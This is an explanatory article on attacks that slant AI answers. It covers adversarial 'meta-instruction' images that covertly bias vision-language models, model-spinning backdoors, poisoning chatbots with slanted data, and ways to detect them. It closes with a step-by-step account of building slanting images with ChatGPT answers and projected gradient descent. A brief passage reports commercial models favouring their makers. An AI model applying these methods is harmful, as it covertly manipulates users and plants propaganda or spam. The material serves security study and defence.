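# Images that covertly slant the answers of vision-language models

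## What is a meta-instruction image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text, for example to describe a photograph or interpret a chart. A meta-instruction image is a picture whose pixels someone has altered slightly to influence how a VLM answers questions about it. The VLM still answers the questions, but with a sentiment, style or political stance that this person chose in advance. The hidden signal in the pixels is the meta-instruction. The user who asks the questions does not know about the alteration, and the model is unmodified.

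Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the technique on a stock chart in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. They showed the chart to LLaVA, an open-source VLM, and asked how the steep fall near the end of the period might affect investor confidence. For the unaltered chart, LLaVA answered that the fall could hurt confidence and make investors more cautious. They then altered the pixels to carry the instruction "Talk with a positive spin" and repeated the question. This time LLaVA answered that the fall "could be an opportunity for investors to buy at a lower price". When the pixels carried the opposite instruction, the answer focused on instability, fear and investors selling to limit their losses. Two other altered versions of the chart caused LLaVA to add a promotion for the cryptocurrency scheme Bitconnect and a link to a malicious website to otherwise ordinary answers.

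LLaVA's answer about the clean chart was already unfavourable, so the negative image mostly made it longer and more alarming. Only the positive image reversed the reading, and it did so partly by changing the subject from how confident investors would feel to what they might buy. Still, a user who saw only that answer would have little reason to suspect the chart. "Slant" here means this sort of shift in the sentiment, tone or political stance of an answer that still addresses the question.

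### How an image reaches the language model

Language models compute with vectors. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common type of image encoder that divides a picture into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder then updates each vector using the others, so that it reflects the wider scene as well as its own patch.

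These vectors have to fit into a model that expects word embeddings. For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, solved this with a single matrix. If Z is the encoder's output for an image, LLaVA computes H = W·Z, where W is a matrix learned in training and the vectors in H have the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model receives H together with the embeddings of the user's question and generates an answer one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues write the whole pipeline as one formula, which in simpler symbols is:

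y = D( T(p) ⊕ V(x) )

Here p is the user's question, x is the image and y is the answer. T is the text encoder, V is the image encoder (including the projection by W), and D is the language model. The sign ⊕ means joining the two sequences of vectors end to end. T(p) and V(x) enter D as the same kind of vectors, and nothing in the formula marks T(p) as a request to obey and V(x) as material to look at, although training makes the model treat images as things to talk about.

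Newer open models keep LLaVA's basic design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a language model and a small merging network between them that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. Qwen3-VL also adds image features directly to the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at more than one point. In the older Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like any other token embeddings. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a similar insertion for Qwen3.5, which its developers trained natively on mixed text, images and video. The route that a meta-instruction takes therefore still exists, but only testing can show whether the images slant newer models' answers.

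### Images as soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of continuous vectors that steers a language model as a written prompt would, but the vectors don't have to correspond to any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a model's weights, placed extra vectors in front of the embedded input, and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent. This method computes how a tiny change in each number in the vectors would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

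The embeddings in a written prompt must come from the vocabulary's fixed list, while those in a soft prompt can also take any value in between. On a model with 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched the results of retraining the entire model, although a five-token soft prompt has only 20,480 adjustable numbers. When Lester and colleagues looked up the words closest to the learned vectors, they mostly could not make sense of them.

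An outside attacker cannot use soft prompts in their original form. Someone who posts on a website can supply text or pictures, which the model's own encoders convert to vectors, but cannot submit vectors directly. Text is a poor substitute because each token maps to one of a fixed set of embeddings. Pixels are much better because a small change in brightness shifts the image encoder's output a little, and thousands of coordinated small changes can shift it a long way in a direction the attacker has computed. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that optimising an image against a VLM is "technically identical to prompt tuning", the method of Lester and colleagues.

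Qi and colleagues also compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts of the same token length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels occupies 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, another open-source VLM, and there are about 10^362,507 such images. Thirty-two tokens of text from a dictionary of 10,000 words allow 10^128 combinations. The smoothness of the space probably matters more than its size, though. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are fine enough that an attacker can treat them as continuous, follow the gradient and round off at the end. An attack through text has to search by substitution, because there is no halfway point between two words. Qi and colleagues found that the same attack took roughly 12 times as much computation with text tokens as with pixels.

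Even so, an image cannot produce just any vector. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried and failed to perturb an image so that its vectors matched those of a written instruction. They attributed this to the "modality gap" between the image encoder and the text embeddings, which come from different models that were not trained to produce similar representations. A meta-instruction is therefore not a written command translated into pixels.

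To make a meta-instruction image, an attacker searches for pixels that affect the model's answers in a way similar to an instruction, regardless of which vectors this involves. The image does not rely on faint lettering. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden text had no effect on the three VLMs they studied (LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP), which could not read even black text on a white background.

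### The perturbation and its budget

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the pixels of the original image, x, to produce the altered image x + δ. To keep the picture looking normal, the attacker caps the size of δ at a perturbation budget, ε. Most of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues measure size by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image, so the constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

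The default budget is 32/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue channels, each with a level from 0 to 255. The budget lets an attacker move every channel by up to 32 levels in either direction, about an eighth of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 88 to 152. The L∞ norm does not limit how many pixels the attacker can change.

This is a fairly generous allowance. Qi and colleagues used 16/255 for the jailbreak image they feature, and *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) cites 8/255 as the constraint in a standard robustness benchmark for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues also test budgets under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which limits the total change and lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest change little. Both kinds of budget are only rough proxies for whether a person notices the change,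 which is what the attacker cares about.

### The user as victim

Meta-instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants something in content that an unsuspecting user later gives to a model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea for text in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that instructions on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when it processed the page, even if the writing was invisible to the human reader. They attributed this weakness to the way applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they already listed manipulated summaries and polarised content among the likely uses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines indirect prompt injection as an attack by a third party, which often harms the model's primary user and may change the model's behaviour too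 subtly for that user to notice.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues extended the attack to images and sound. They pointed out that cutting a chatbot off from the internet does not help, because its user can still give it the image. An attacker might put the image in a marketing email, or use it as the candidate's photo on a CV, and rely on the recipient to ask a chatbot about it.

In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controls only the image and cannot insert text into the conversation or tamper with the model. (Model spinning, an older attack with similar aims, instead trains the model to slant its outputs whenever a trigger word appears.) The attacker posts the image on a website or sends it in a message, and the victim later submits it to a VLM, either directly or through an application that adds its own prompt. The attacker needs access to some VLM to compute the perturbation,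 though not necessarily the one the victim will use.

The attacker also does not know what the victim will ask, only that the question will be about the image. Someone looking at the stock chart might ask whether to sell, what happened in the last quarter, or what the axes show. The same image has to slant the answers to all of these questions.

### Slanted, but still an answer

Zhang and colleagues formalize this requirement as two conditions. Let z be the meta-objective, the property the attacker wants the answers to have, such as positive sentiment or Republican bias.

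- α(y, z) equals 1 if the answer y has the property z, and 0 otherwise.
- β(p, x, y) equals 1 if y is an appropriate response to the question p about the image x, and 0 otherwise.

The attack succeeds when the model's answer y about the altered image gives both α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x + δ, y) = 1. If β = 0, the victim receives an answer that does not fit the question and may realise something is wrong. In the experiments, other models compute both values. For example, a sentiment classifier might compute α and ChatGPT might compute β.

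Both conditions are less precise than the notation suggests. An answer can satisfy α without any attack. For example, LLaVA's answer about the unaltered stock chart already met the negative-sentiment objective. Any measurement therefore has to use the clean rate as its baseline, which is the share of answers about the unaltered image that already meet the meta-objective.

β requires an appropriate answer, but an appropriate answer need not be balanced. In *Soft Prompts Go Hard*, an earlier version of the same work, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why this leaves the attacker so much room. In a classification task each image has a single correct label, whereas a generative model can give many plausible answers to the same question, and the attacker only has to move the answer within that range.

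The limit of this range is a matter of judgement. In another demonstration, LLaVA correctly identified the colour of an apple as red under both a Democratic and a Republican meta-instruction. When it was asked what the colour represents, its answer was the redistribution of wealth under the Democratic meta-instruction and the blood of Americans who died for freedom under the Republican one. Both replies address the question, but most users would surely find them strange.

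### How other adversarial images differ

Meta-instruction images use small perturbations, as other attacks on VLMs do, but the model's answers to a single question are enough to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA a diagram from their own paper and asked what meta-instructions are in that paper. For the clean diagram, the model answered that they are instructions for controlling a model's behaviour. With a positive meta-instruction in the pixels, it gave a similar explanation and called the idea brilliant. With a negative one, it gave something closer to a jibe than an explanation, calling the term a fancy way of saying "no practical use".

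A fixed-output image makes the model produce the same text regardless of the question. In this case the reply was "Yes, this is an excellent paper!", which would pass as an answer to whether the paper is good but makes no sense as a definition. Bailey and colleagues built such images, including one that made LLaVA tell users to download a guide from malware.com. This could be used for phishing, but a follow-up question would expose it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues partly solved this problem by forcing the model to announce in its first reply that it will always follow a certain instruction. Because that reply stays in the conversation history, the model's later answers obey the instruction while still addressing the user's questions. However, the user can read the instruction on the screen, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that the attack is not stealthy.

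Jailbreak images aim to defeat a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues optimised an image to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences, and found that it also made models comply with harmful requests unrelated to those sentences. In that setting the user is the attacker, so it does not matter whether the output fits the picture. When asked about the diagram, a model given such an image responds either normally or with something harmful and off topic. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model was asked what the paper mainly focuses on and replied that "humans are a plague on the earth".

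An ordinary adversarial example makes a model misperceive the picture. If the perturbation made LLaVA mistake the diagram for a subway map, for example, LLaVA would answer the question about the wrong object. In this case, the attacker wants condition β to fail.

The method most similar to the meta-instruction is one that Bailey and colleagues call prompt matching. They optimised an image so that LLaVA would respond to each question as if a particular written prompt had come first, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome. The answers vary with the question, as they do under a meta-instruction. But the training questions came from a general collection of text instructions, so the optimisation didn't push the model towards answers about the picture. And because the target is the model's own response to a written prompt, the image can at best do what the prompt would have done.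 Zhang and colleagues instead optimise towards answers about the specific image, which ChatGPT writes. This lets some of their images do more than an explicit instruction, which is the same request written in the text prompt. For example, MiniGPT-4 declined a written request to talk like Harry Potter, but when given a photo of a lake with the equivalent meta-instruction in its pixels, it answered that Hogwarts lake is most crowded in the summertime.

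## How were language models first trained to spin their answers?

Meta-instruction images grew out of an older attack on text models. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed how to train a model that handles most texts normally but slants its output whenever the input contains a chosen word, an attack they called model spinning. A first version, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), introduced the idea with summaries that express a chosen sentiment. Both researchers later co-wrote the work on meta-instructions.

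The targets were sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, such as an article into a summary. They were small by today's standards; the main summariser, BART-base, has 140 million parameters.

### Many acceptable outputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a particular input, called the trigger, activates. For example, a backdoored sentiment classifier might label a hostile review "positive" whenever it contains the trigger. The review has one correct label, so the backdoored output is wrong.

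Two people can summarise or translate the same article in different words, with different emphasis, and both can be right. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed that this gives an attacker a set of acceptable outputs to choose from, some of which are slanted. Spinning is impossible when a task has a single correct output, as in labelling the parts of speech in a sentence.

They call the result a meta-backdoor. An ordinary backdoor is meant to produce a fixed output, while a meta-backdoor is meant to produce output with a certain property, such as positive sentiment. As with conditions α and β for meta-instruction images, the output must have this property when the trigger is present, and the model must still do its main job well.

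The trigger is an ordinary name, such as a politician's or a company's, and the attacker doesn't need to control the input. A summariser with positive spin should write a favourable summary of any article that mentions the name, including articles by people with no connection to the attacker.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the resulting threat propaganda-as-a-service, in which someone chooses a name and a spin and gets a model trained to match. They use "propaganda" narrowly, to mean biased speech. The attacker could run the spun model and post its output on social media, or could slip the model or its outputs into the supply chain that other people use to build their own models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left it to future user studies to test whether people would find such text persuasive.

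### Gradients through a sentiment classifier

In 2021, an attacker could not easily get slanted examples, the obvious training data for a spun model. Nobody has written thousands of glowing summaries about a politician who entered politics last month, and generating them would have required a model that already wrote such summaries, which is what the attacker was trying to build.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used a second model to score the summaries during training. For sentiment, they used an existing classifier trained on Yelp reviews. They froze the classifier and adjusted only the summariser.

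The classifier takes words as input, but the summariser computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position. Gradient descent can't work through the step of picking a word from those scores, because the choice changes abruptly. Slightly raising the score for "brave" usually changes nothing, until at some point it changes which word is picked.

Their solution was to skip the choice and give the classifier a blend of all the candidate words. The softmax function converts the summariser's scores into probabilities. Multiplying these by the classifier's embedding matrix, W, gives an average of the word embeddings, weighted by probability. If the summariser assigns 60% to "lion" and 40% to "animal", for instance, the blend is 0.6 times the embedding of "lion" plus 0.4 times that of "animal". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call these blends pseudo-words. In symbols, with θ for the summariser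 and φ for the classifier, the classifier computes

φ( softmax(θ(x)) · W )

Every step is now smooth, so the attacker can calculate how each weight in the summariser affects the classifier's output. Like the vectors in a soft prompt, pseudo-words can lie between the embeddings of real words. The training shifts the summariser's probabilities across the whole vocabulary without forcing in any particular word, so the model can still use words that suit the article.

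The attacker also needs articles that contain the trigger. Inserting the trigger at random into an article but not into its reference summary teaches the model never to mention it in its own summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore chose a name that appeared in both the article and its summary, and replaced it with the trigger in both. In most experiments the trigger was "Bolshevik".

The training minimises a loss with four terms:

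ℓ = α·M(x, y) + (1 − α)·S(x\*, z) + (1/c)·[ α·M(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·S(x, z̄) ]

Here x is an ordinary article with reference summary y, and x\* and ỹ are the same pair with the trigger inserted. M measures how badly the model summarises. S measures how far the classifier's output is from a target label. The attacker wants the label z (say, "positive"), and z̄ is its opposite.

- M(x, y) prevents the model from getting worse at ordinary articles.
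- S(x\*, z) is the spin itself. It prevents summaries of triggered articles from staying as they were.
- M(x\*, ỹ) prevents the model from satisfying the classifier with cheerful nonsense when the trigger appears.
- S(x, z̄) prevents the spin from leaking into articles without the trigger, by pushing those summaries towards the opposite label.

The coefficient α balances accuracy against spin, and a larger c gives the last two terms less weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used c = 4 for summaries. When they dropped the last two terms, the classifier rated 99.5% of triggered summaries positive, but the summaries shared almost no words with the references. With both terms at full weight (c = 1), only 43.1% of triggered summaries were positive, barely more than the original model's 41.2%. Summaries without the trigger fell to 21.7% positive, so the term meant to stop leakage had in effect given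 summaries of ordinary articles a negative spin.

### What the spun models wrote

One test article, from the BBC, reports that a three-year-old lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa. It mentions in passing that a lion at a different park killed a tourist the week before. The original model's summary mentions only the escape. With the trigger inserted, the positive-spin model's summary refers to "a badass lion", and the summary from a model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had trained to produce insults refers to "a lazy lion". The negative-spin model's summary adds that the escape came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion".

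The negative summary is by far the best spin. Its slant comes from including a fact from the article. Nothing in the article supports "badass" or "lazy", and most readers would probably find either word odd in a news summary.

The quality metric, ROUGE-1, doesn't capture this difference because it measures the overlap in single words between a model's summary and one written by a person. The original summary of the lion story scores 47.6, the negative one 42.9, and the one about the lazy lion 56.2. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov rely on this word overlap when they report that quality barely fell.

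The table gives their main results. Each percentage is the share of outputs that have the property the attacker wanted, according to the classifier. XSum is a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. "Success" means that the output supports the hypothesis "success", according to a model that checks whether one text entails another. BLEU is a word-overlap score for translations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity is better.

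| Task and spin | Original model | Spun, no trigger | Spun, with trigger | Quality, original → spun with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum summaries, positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 |
| XSum summaries, "success" | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 38.8 |
| GPT-2 text generation, positive | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% | Perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 |
| German–English translation, sentiment | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 |
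| Russian–English translation, sentiment | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 → 25.2 |

The gains probably overstate what a reader would notice, because the attacker had trained against the same classifier that measured success. GPT-2's 94.4% therefore probably doesn't mean near-total control. One sample passage uses "fantastic" three times in four sentences, and has South Africa's president calling a killing horrific while boasting of "fantastic protection measures". Some of the increase must come from words that raise the classifier's score but would seem strange to a person.

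The spun models also did not always behave normally without the trigger. GPT-2's output became noticeably less positive. On a collection of patents, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3% without the trigger, and rose only to 91.7% with it.

The gain in positive summaries also varied by trigger, ranging across 15 names from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". The gain was 26.8 points for the made-up name "Mark De Man", so the attack doesn't depend on existing text about its subject.

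Even with "Bolshevik", about a third of triggered summaries were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two reasons: the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker doesn't control, and some articles are so negative that no coherent summary of them could be positive.

### Passing the spin on

In a supply-chain attack, the victim trains the final model, and the spin has to survive that training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three routes, all with positive spin on XSum:

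- Poisoned data: a spun model wrote 79,960 summaries, which they added to the 204,045 genuine training examples. A clean model trained on the mixture gave 12.5 points more positive summaries on triggered articles.
- A spun pre-trained model, which the victim then trained to summarise: 6.4 points.
- A spun summariser, which the victim trained further on clean data: 3.6 points.

Clean training thus removed most of the spin, and the most effective route required poisoning 28% of the training set, which few attackers could manage. Later work suggests that attackers might need far fewer poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. However, that backdoor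 made the models produce gibberish, which is a much cruder behaviour than spin.

### Spun chatbots

By 2023, attackers no longer needed pseudo-words to get around the shortage of slanted examples, because chatbots could write the examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) had an OpenAI model answer questions about Joe Biden, with an added request to make the sentiment subtly more negative. They then deleted the request and trained another model, Alpaca, on the questions and slanted answers, using the topic as the trigger instead of a specific word.

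With just 52 such examples, 0.1% of the training data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 it reached 44.5%, whereas explicitly instructing the clean model produced only 11%. Alpaca was poor at following the written instruction, so training could produce a slant that the instruction could not, as some meta-instruction images also can. With the slant, GPT-4's rating of the Biden answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10.

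In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran over 1,000 evaluations of this kind of attack, mostly on Llama-2, and found negative slant much easier to plant than positive. On a negativity scale from 0 to 1, the clean model scored 0.13. The strongest negative backdoor raised this to 0.61, while the best positive one only lowered it to 0.10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found the reverse on BBC news, where positive spin gained 24.1 points and negative spin 14.8. Much of this difference is probably because Llama-2 was already positive about nearly everything, so it could not become much more positive, while most of the BBC summaries were already negative.

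In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent invent natural trigger phrases and write the poisoned examples. After training on 200 of these examples, Llama-3.1-8B recommended the attacker's chosen brand about 96% of the time when the trigger appeared.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 without a trigger. They used 200 right-leaning answers about economics, all factually defensible, and the model's answers on unrelated topics such as criminal justice also moved to the right. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The measured shift depended on the test. When asked open questions, such as what it thinks about a given group, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original gave none. On an external opinion survey, its partisan score moved only from +0.05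 to +0.01.

Something resembling spin also occurs in commercial models. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers' controversies than other models were. They found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The slant appears only on certain topics, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

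### Finding a spun model

Many defences against backdoors look for inputs on which a model switches from the right label to a wrong one. This doesn't work for spin, as there is no single right output to compare with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence instead measures how much a name changes the output:

1. Take a set of test articles and a list of names that might be triggers.
2. Insert one name into every article, and run the model on the original and altered versions.
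3. Convert each pair of outputs into vectors that represent their meaning, and average the distance between them over all the articles.
4. Repeat for every name, and flag any whose average distance is far above the rest.

In the last step, they compute a score for each name, (d − m) / (1.4826 · MAD), where d is the name's average distance, m is the median over all names, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. If a name scores above 2.24, they classify the model as spun. They tested this method on three models with the trigger "Twitter", using 40 company names as candidates, and it identified the trigger. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because its meaning is similar.

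The defender only needs query access to the model and doesn't need to know what the spin is. But the trigger has to be on the defender's list of names, and each name requires a run over the whole test set. This is feasible for large companies and national politicians, but much less so for a trigger nobody has thought of. An attacker can try to evade the check by training the model to give similar outputs with and without the trigger, but this also weakens the spin.

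Newer detectors don't need a list. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It was less complete on a backdoor with more varied outputs, which is harder to detect and closer to spin.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models favoured economic redistribution only when a user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Its trigger prompts scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, a clear signal but the weakest among the eight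 backdoored models. The method requires the suspect model's weights and a clean reference model, and they tested it only on text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Removing the slant is harder than finding it. Das and colleagues got the best results from CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those of a clean model as the suspect model generates its answer, but it requires running two models at once. A method that retrains the suspect model left much of the negative slant in place in some cases and made the model worse at general knowledge questions.

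### From the weights to an image

Zhang and colleagues describe meta-instructions as the inference-time equivalent of model spinning. All the attacks above require someone to change a model's weights or training data before the victim uses it. With a meta-instruction, the attacker changes only a picture, so the victim can use an unmodified model from a reputable developer. The attack also needs no trigger word, because the slant is meant to apply to any question about the picture.

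This makes the defences above largely irrelevant. Nothing is wrong with the model, so an audit would find no problem. A defender has to examine the image or notice that the answers change when the image does.

In return, the attacker has less reach than with a spun summariser, which can slant its summary of every article that mentions a chosen name, for everyone who uses it, including articles the attacker has never seen. A meta-instruction affects only conversations that include the altered picture, and the attacker has to compute a perturbation for each picture.

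## How is a slanting image made?

To slant a model's answers about a picture, an attacker needs examples of slanted answers and a way to find pixels that make the model give similar ones. Zhang and colleagues get the examples from ChatGPT and search for the pixels by gradient descent. The attacker chooses the picture and the slant, and nearly all the other steps are automated.

### The questions and answers

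The attacker can't know what the victim will ask, so the first step is to guess the questions. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) each picture with a label for what it shows, and asked for questions about the labelled subject. They collected 100 questions for each of 15 photographs, ten from MS COCO and five from ImageNet, two image collections commonly used in computer vision research.

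They then had ChatGPT answer the questions with the slant they wanted. For sentiment, the prompt asked for answers with a positive, negative or neutral "spin". For politics, it asked for answers with "Republican bias" or "Democratic bias". Other prompts asked for formal or informal answers, or for answers in English, French or Spanish. For spam, ChatGPT added a sentence recommending Bitconnect after each answer. For the last of the twelve meta-objectives, it added an invitation to visit a malicious link.

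ChatGPT does not always comply, so an evaluator model checks the answers. Let c(yᵢ, z) equal 1 if the evaluator finds that the answer yᵢ has the property z, and 0 otherwise. For N answers, the share that complies is

φ = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(yᵢ, z)

Zhang and colleagues repeated the generation if φ was below 0.8, so at least 80 of the 100 answers had to pass. But they also kept the answers that failed.

They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to train the image and kept the other 60% for testing. If the failures fall evenly across the set, as many as 8 of the 40 training answers may lack the slant, which probably weakens the attack a little. The failures don't affect the test, where they used only the questions and checked the VLM's own answers.

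In their earlier version, Zhang and colleagues also trained on 40 questions per picture, but they tested on only 20, with five pictures. The larger test in the later version makes the measured success rates more reliable. However, ChatGPT still generated the test questions from the same prompt as the training questions. Real users may ask things that ChatGPT would not, and an application may add its own prompt. An attacker needs the slant to work in those cases too, but the test only measures whether it carries over to similar questions.

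### Whose idea of Republican bias?

The prompts do not define any of these slants. "Republican bias" means whatever ChatGPT writes when asked for it, and the optimisation then pushes the VLM towards that text. This may be why LLaVA's partisan answers about the red apple were so strange. MS COCO and ImageNet mostly contain everyday objects and scenes, and it is hard to give a partisan answer about fruit without bringing in topics such as war or the redistribution of wealth.

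The results also depend on how the classifiers used to evaluate the answers define what they measure. For sentiment, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained on about 124 million tweets. To screen the political answers, they used *distilbert-political-tweets*, a small classifier trained on 99,693 tweets that US senators posted in 2021. According to its description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it labels about 91% of its evaluation tweets correctly, but this accuracy may not hold for longer texts, and ChatGPT's answers could easily be longer than a tweet.

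This classifier also has only two labels, Democratic and Republican. It must assign one of them even to a statement that an apple is ripe, so the check cannot reliably detect an answer with no political content.

Zhang and colleagues instead used ChatGPT to judge whether each of the VLM's political answers in the final test had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or none. This is more sensible, but it means that ChatGPT both wrote the training answers and marked the results. If ChatGPT misrepresents what Republicans believe in the training answers, it probably repeats the error when marking. The sentiment test has a similar problem, because the same classifier screens the training answers and scores the VLM's.

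An attacker can control the training answers more closely by giving ChatGPT a more specific instruction. In a demonstration with a photograph of armed men, one meta-instruction was to interpret them as "liberation forces fighting for freedom", and another was to interpret them as terrorists. An attacker could also write the 40 training answers by hand, since the rest of the method works with any text. That might allow subtler slants, such as answers that are accurate but leave out unwelcome facts. An evaluator trained on tweets might well reject such answers because it doesn't detect the slant, so the 80% rule probably favours slants that are easy to see.

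### The training objective

The next step is to find a perturbation δ that makes the VLM likely to give ChatGPT's slanted answers. Let pᵢ be a question and yᵢ the slanted answer to it. As before, x is the original image, T and V are the text and image encoders, and D is the language model. The problem is:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ L( D( T(pᵢ) ⊕ V(x + δ) ), yᵢ ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The model's weights stay fixed, and only δ changes. L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how improbable the target answer is according to the model. For each token in the target answer, the software gives the model the question, the picture and the answer's earlier tokens, then looks up the probability that the model assigns to that token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

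Suppose the target answer calls a fall in a share price an "opportunity". This word adds 4.6 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.7 if a change in the pixels raises that probability to 50%.

The loss depends on the model's word probabilities, not on which word it would pick, so it changes smoothly as the pixels change. This lets the attacker calculate the gradient back through the language model and the image encoder to each pixel. Model spinning needed pseudo-words because a classifier had to process the summariser's output during training. For a slanting image, the evaluator only screens the answers beforehand, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through it.

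The objective is also simpler than the four-term loss used for spinning. It has no separate terms for slant and accuracy, because ChatGPT's answers are supposed to have the slant (α) and answer the question (β), and a VLM that imitates them well should do the same.

Cross-entropy gives the slant no special weight, and most words in a slanted answer would also appear in a neutral one. An image can therefore lower the loss by making the VLM match ChatGPT's style or usual length without adopting much of the slant. Preference-based training addresses this problem by comparing wanted answers with unwanted ones.

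### One pixel under projected gradient descent

Zhang and colleagues search for δ with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps and keeps it within the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD both to attack image classifiers and to train more robust ones. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has since become the standard attack for evaluating defences.

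Mądry and colleagues wanted classifiers to make mistakes, so their version increases the loss. A slanting attack lowers the loss, which only requires a change of sign:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − s · sign(∇L) )

Here xₜ is the altered picture after t steps. The gradient, ∇L, contains a number for each colour channel of each pixel, which measures how the loss would change if that channel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The step size, s, is one brightness level (1/255) in these experiments. The projection, Π, moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit.

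Take again the red value of 120, which the default budget keeps between 88 and 152. The search works as follows:

1. The software runs the VLM on a batch of eight question-answer pairs and computes the gradient of the loss.
2. If a higher red value would lower the loss, the value rises to 121. If it would raise the loss, the value falls to 119.
3. The projection checks the limits. Both 119 and 121 are allowed, so it changes nothing.
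4. The software repeats these steps with another batch. If the gradient favours a higher value every time, the pixel reaches 152 after 32 steps. The next step would take it to 153, and the projection returns it to 152.

The search runs for 2,000 steps, so the value can change direction often. A red value of 152 might help at first but hinder the search later, once the surrounding pixels have changed or a different batch of questions comes up. With 40 training pairs and eight in each batch, the search uses each pair about 400 times.

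PGD changes all the values in the image at the same time. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a single gradient computation gives the direction for each one. Because PGD ignores the size of the gradient, a value that barely affects the answer moves as far in each step as one that affects it a lot. This suits the L∞ norm, which limits each value separately, so changing one value less wouldn't allow another to change more. Under an L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the perturbation, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits.

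An older method, the fast gradient sign method, uses the whole budget in a single step. The red value would jump to 88 or 152. But the gradient describes only what happens near the current picture, so it may be inaccurate after a jump of 32 levels in every channel. PGD is much more effective because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

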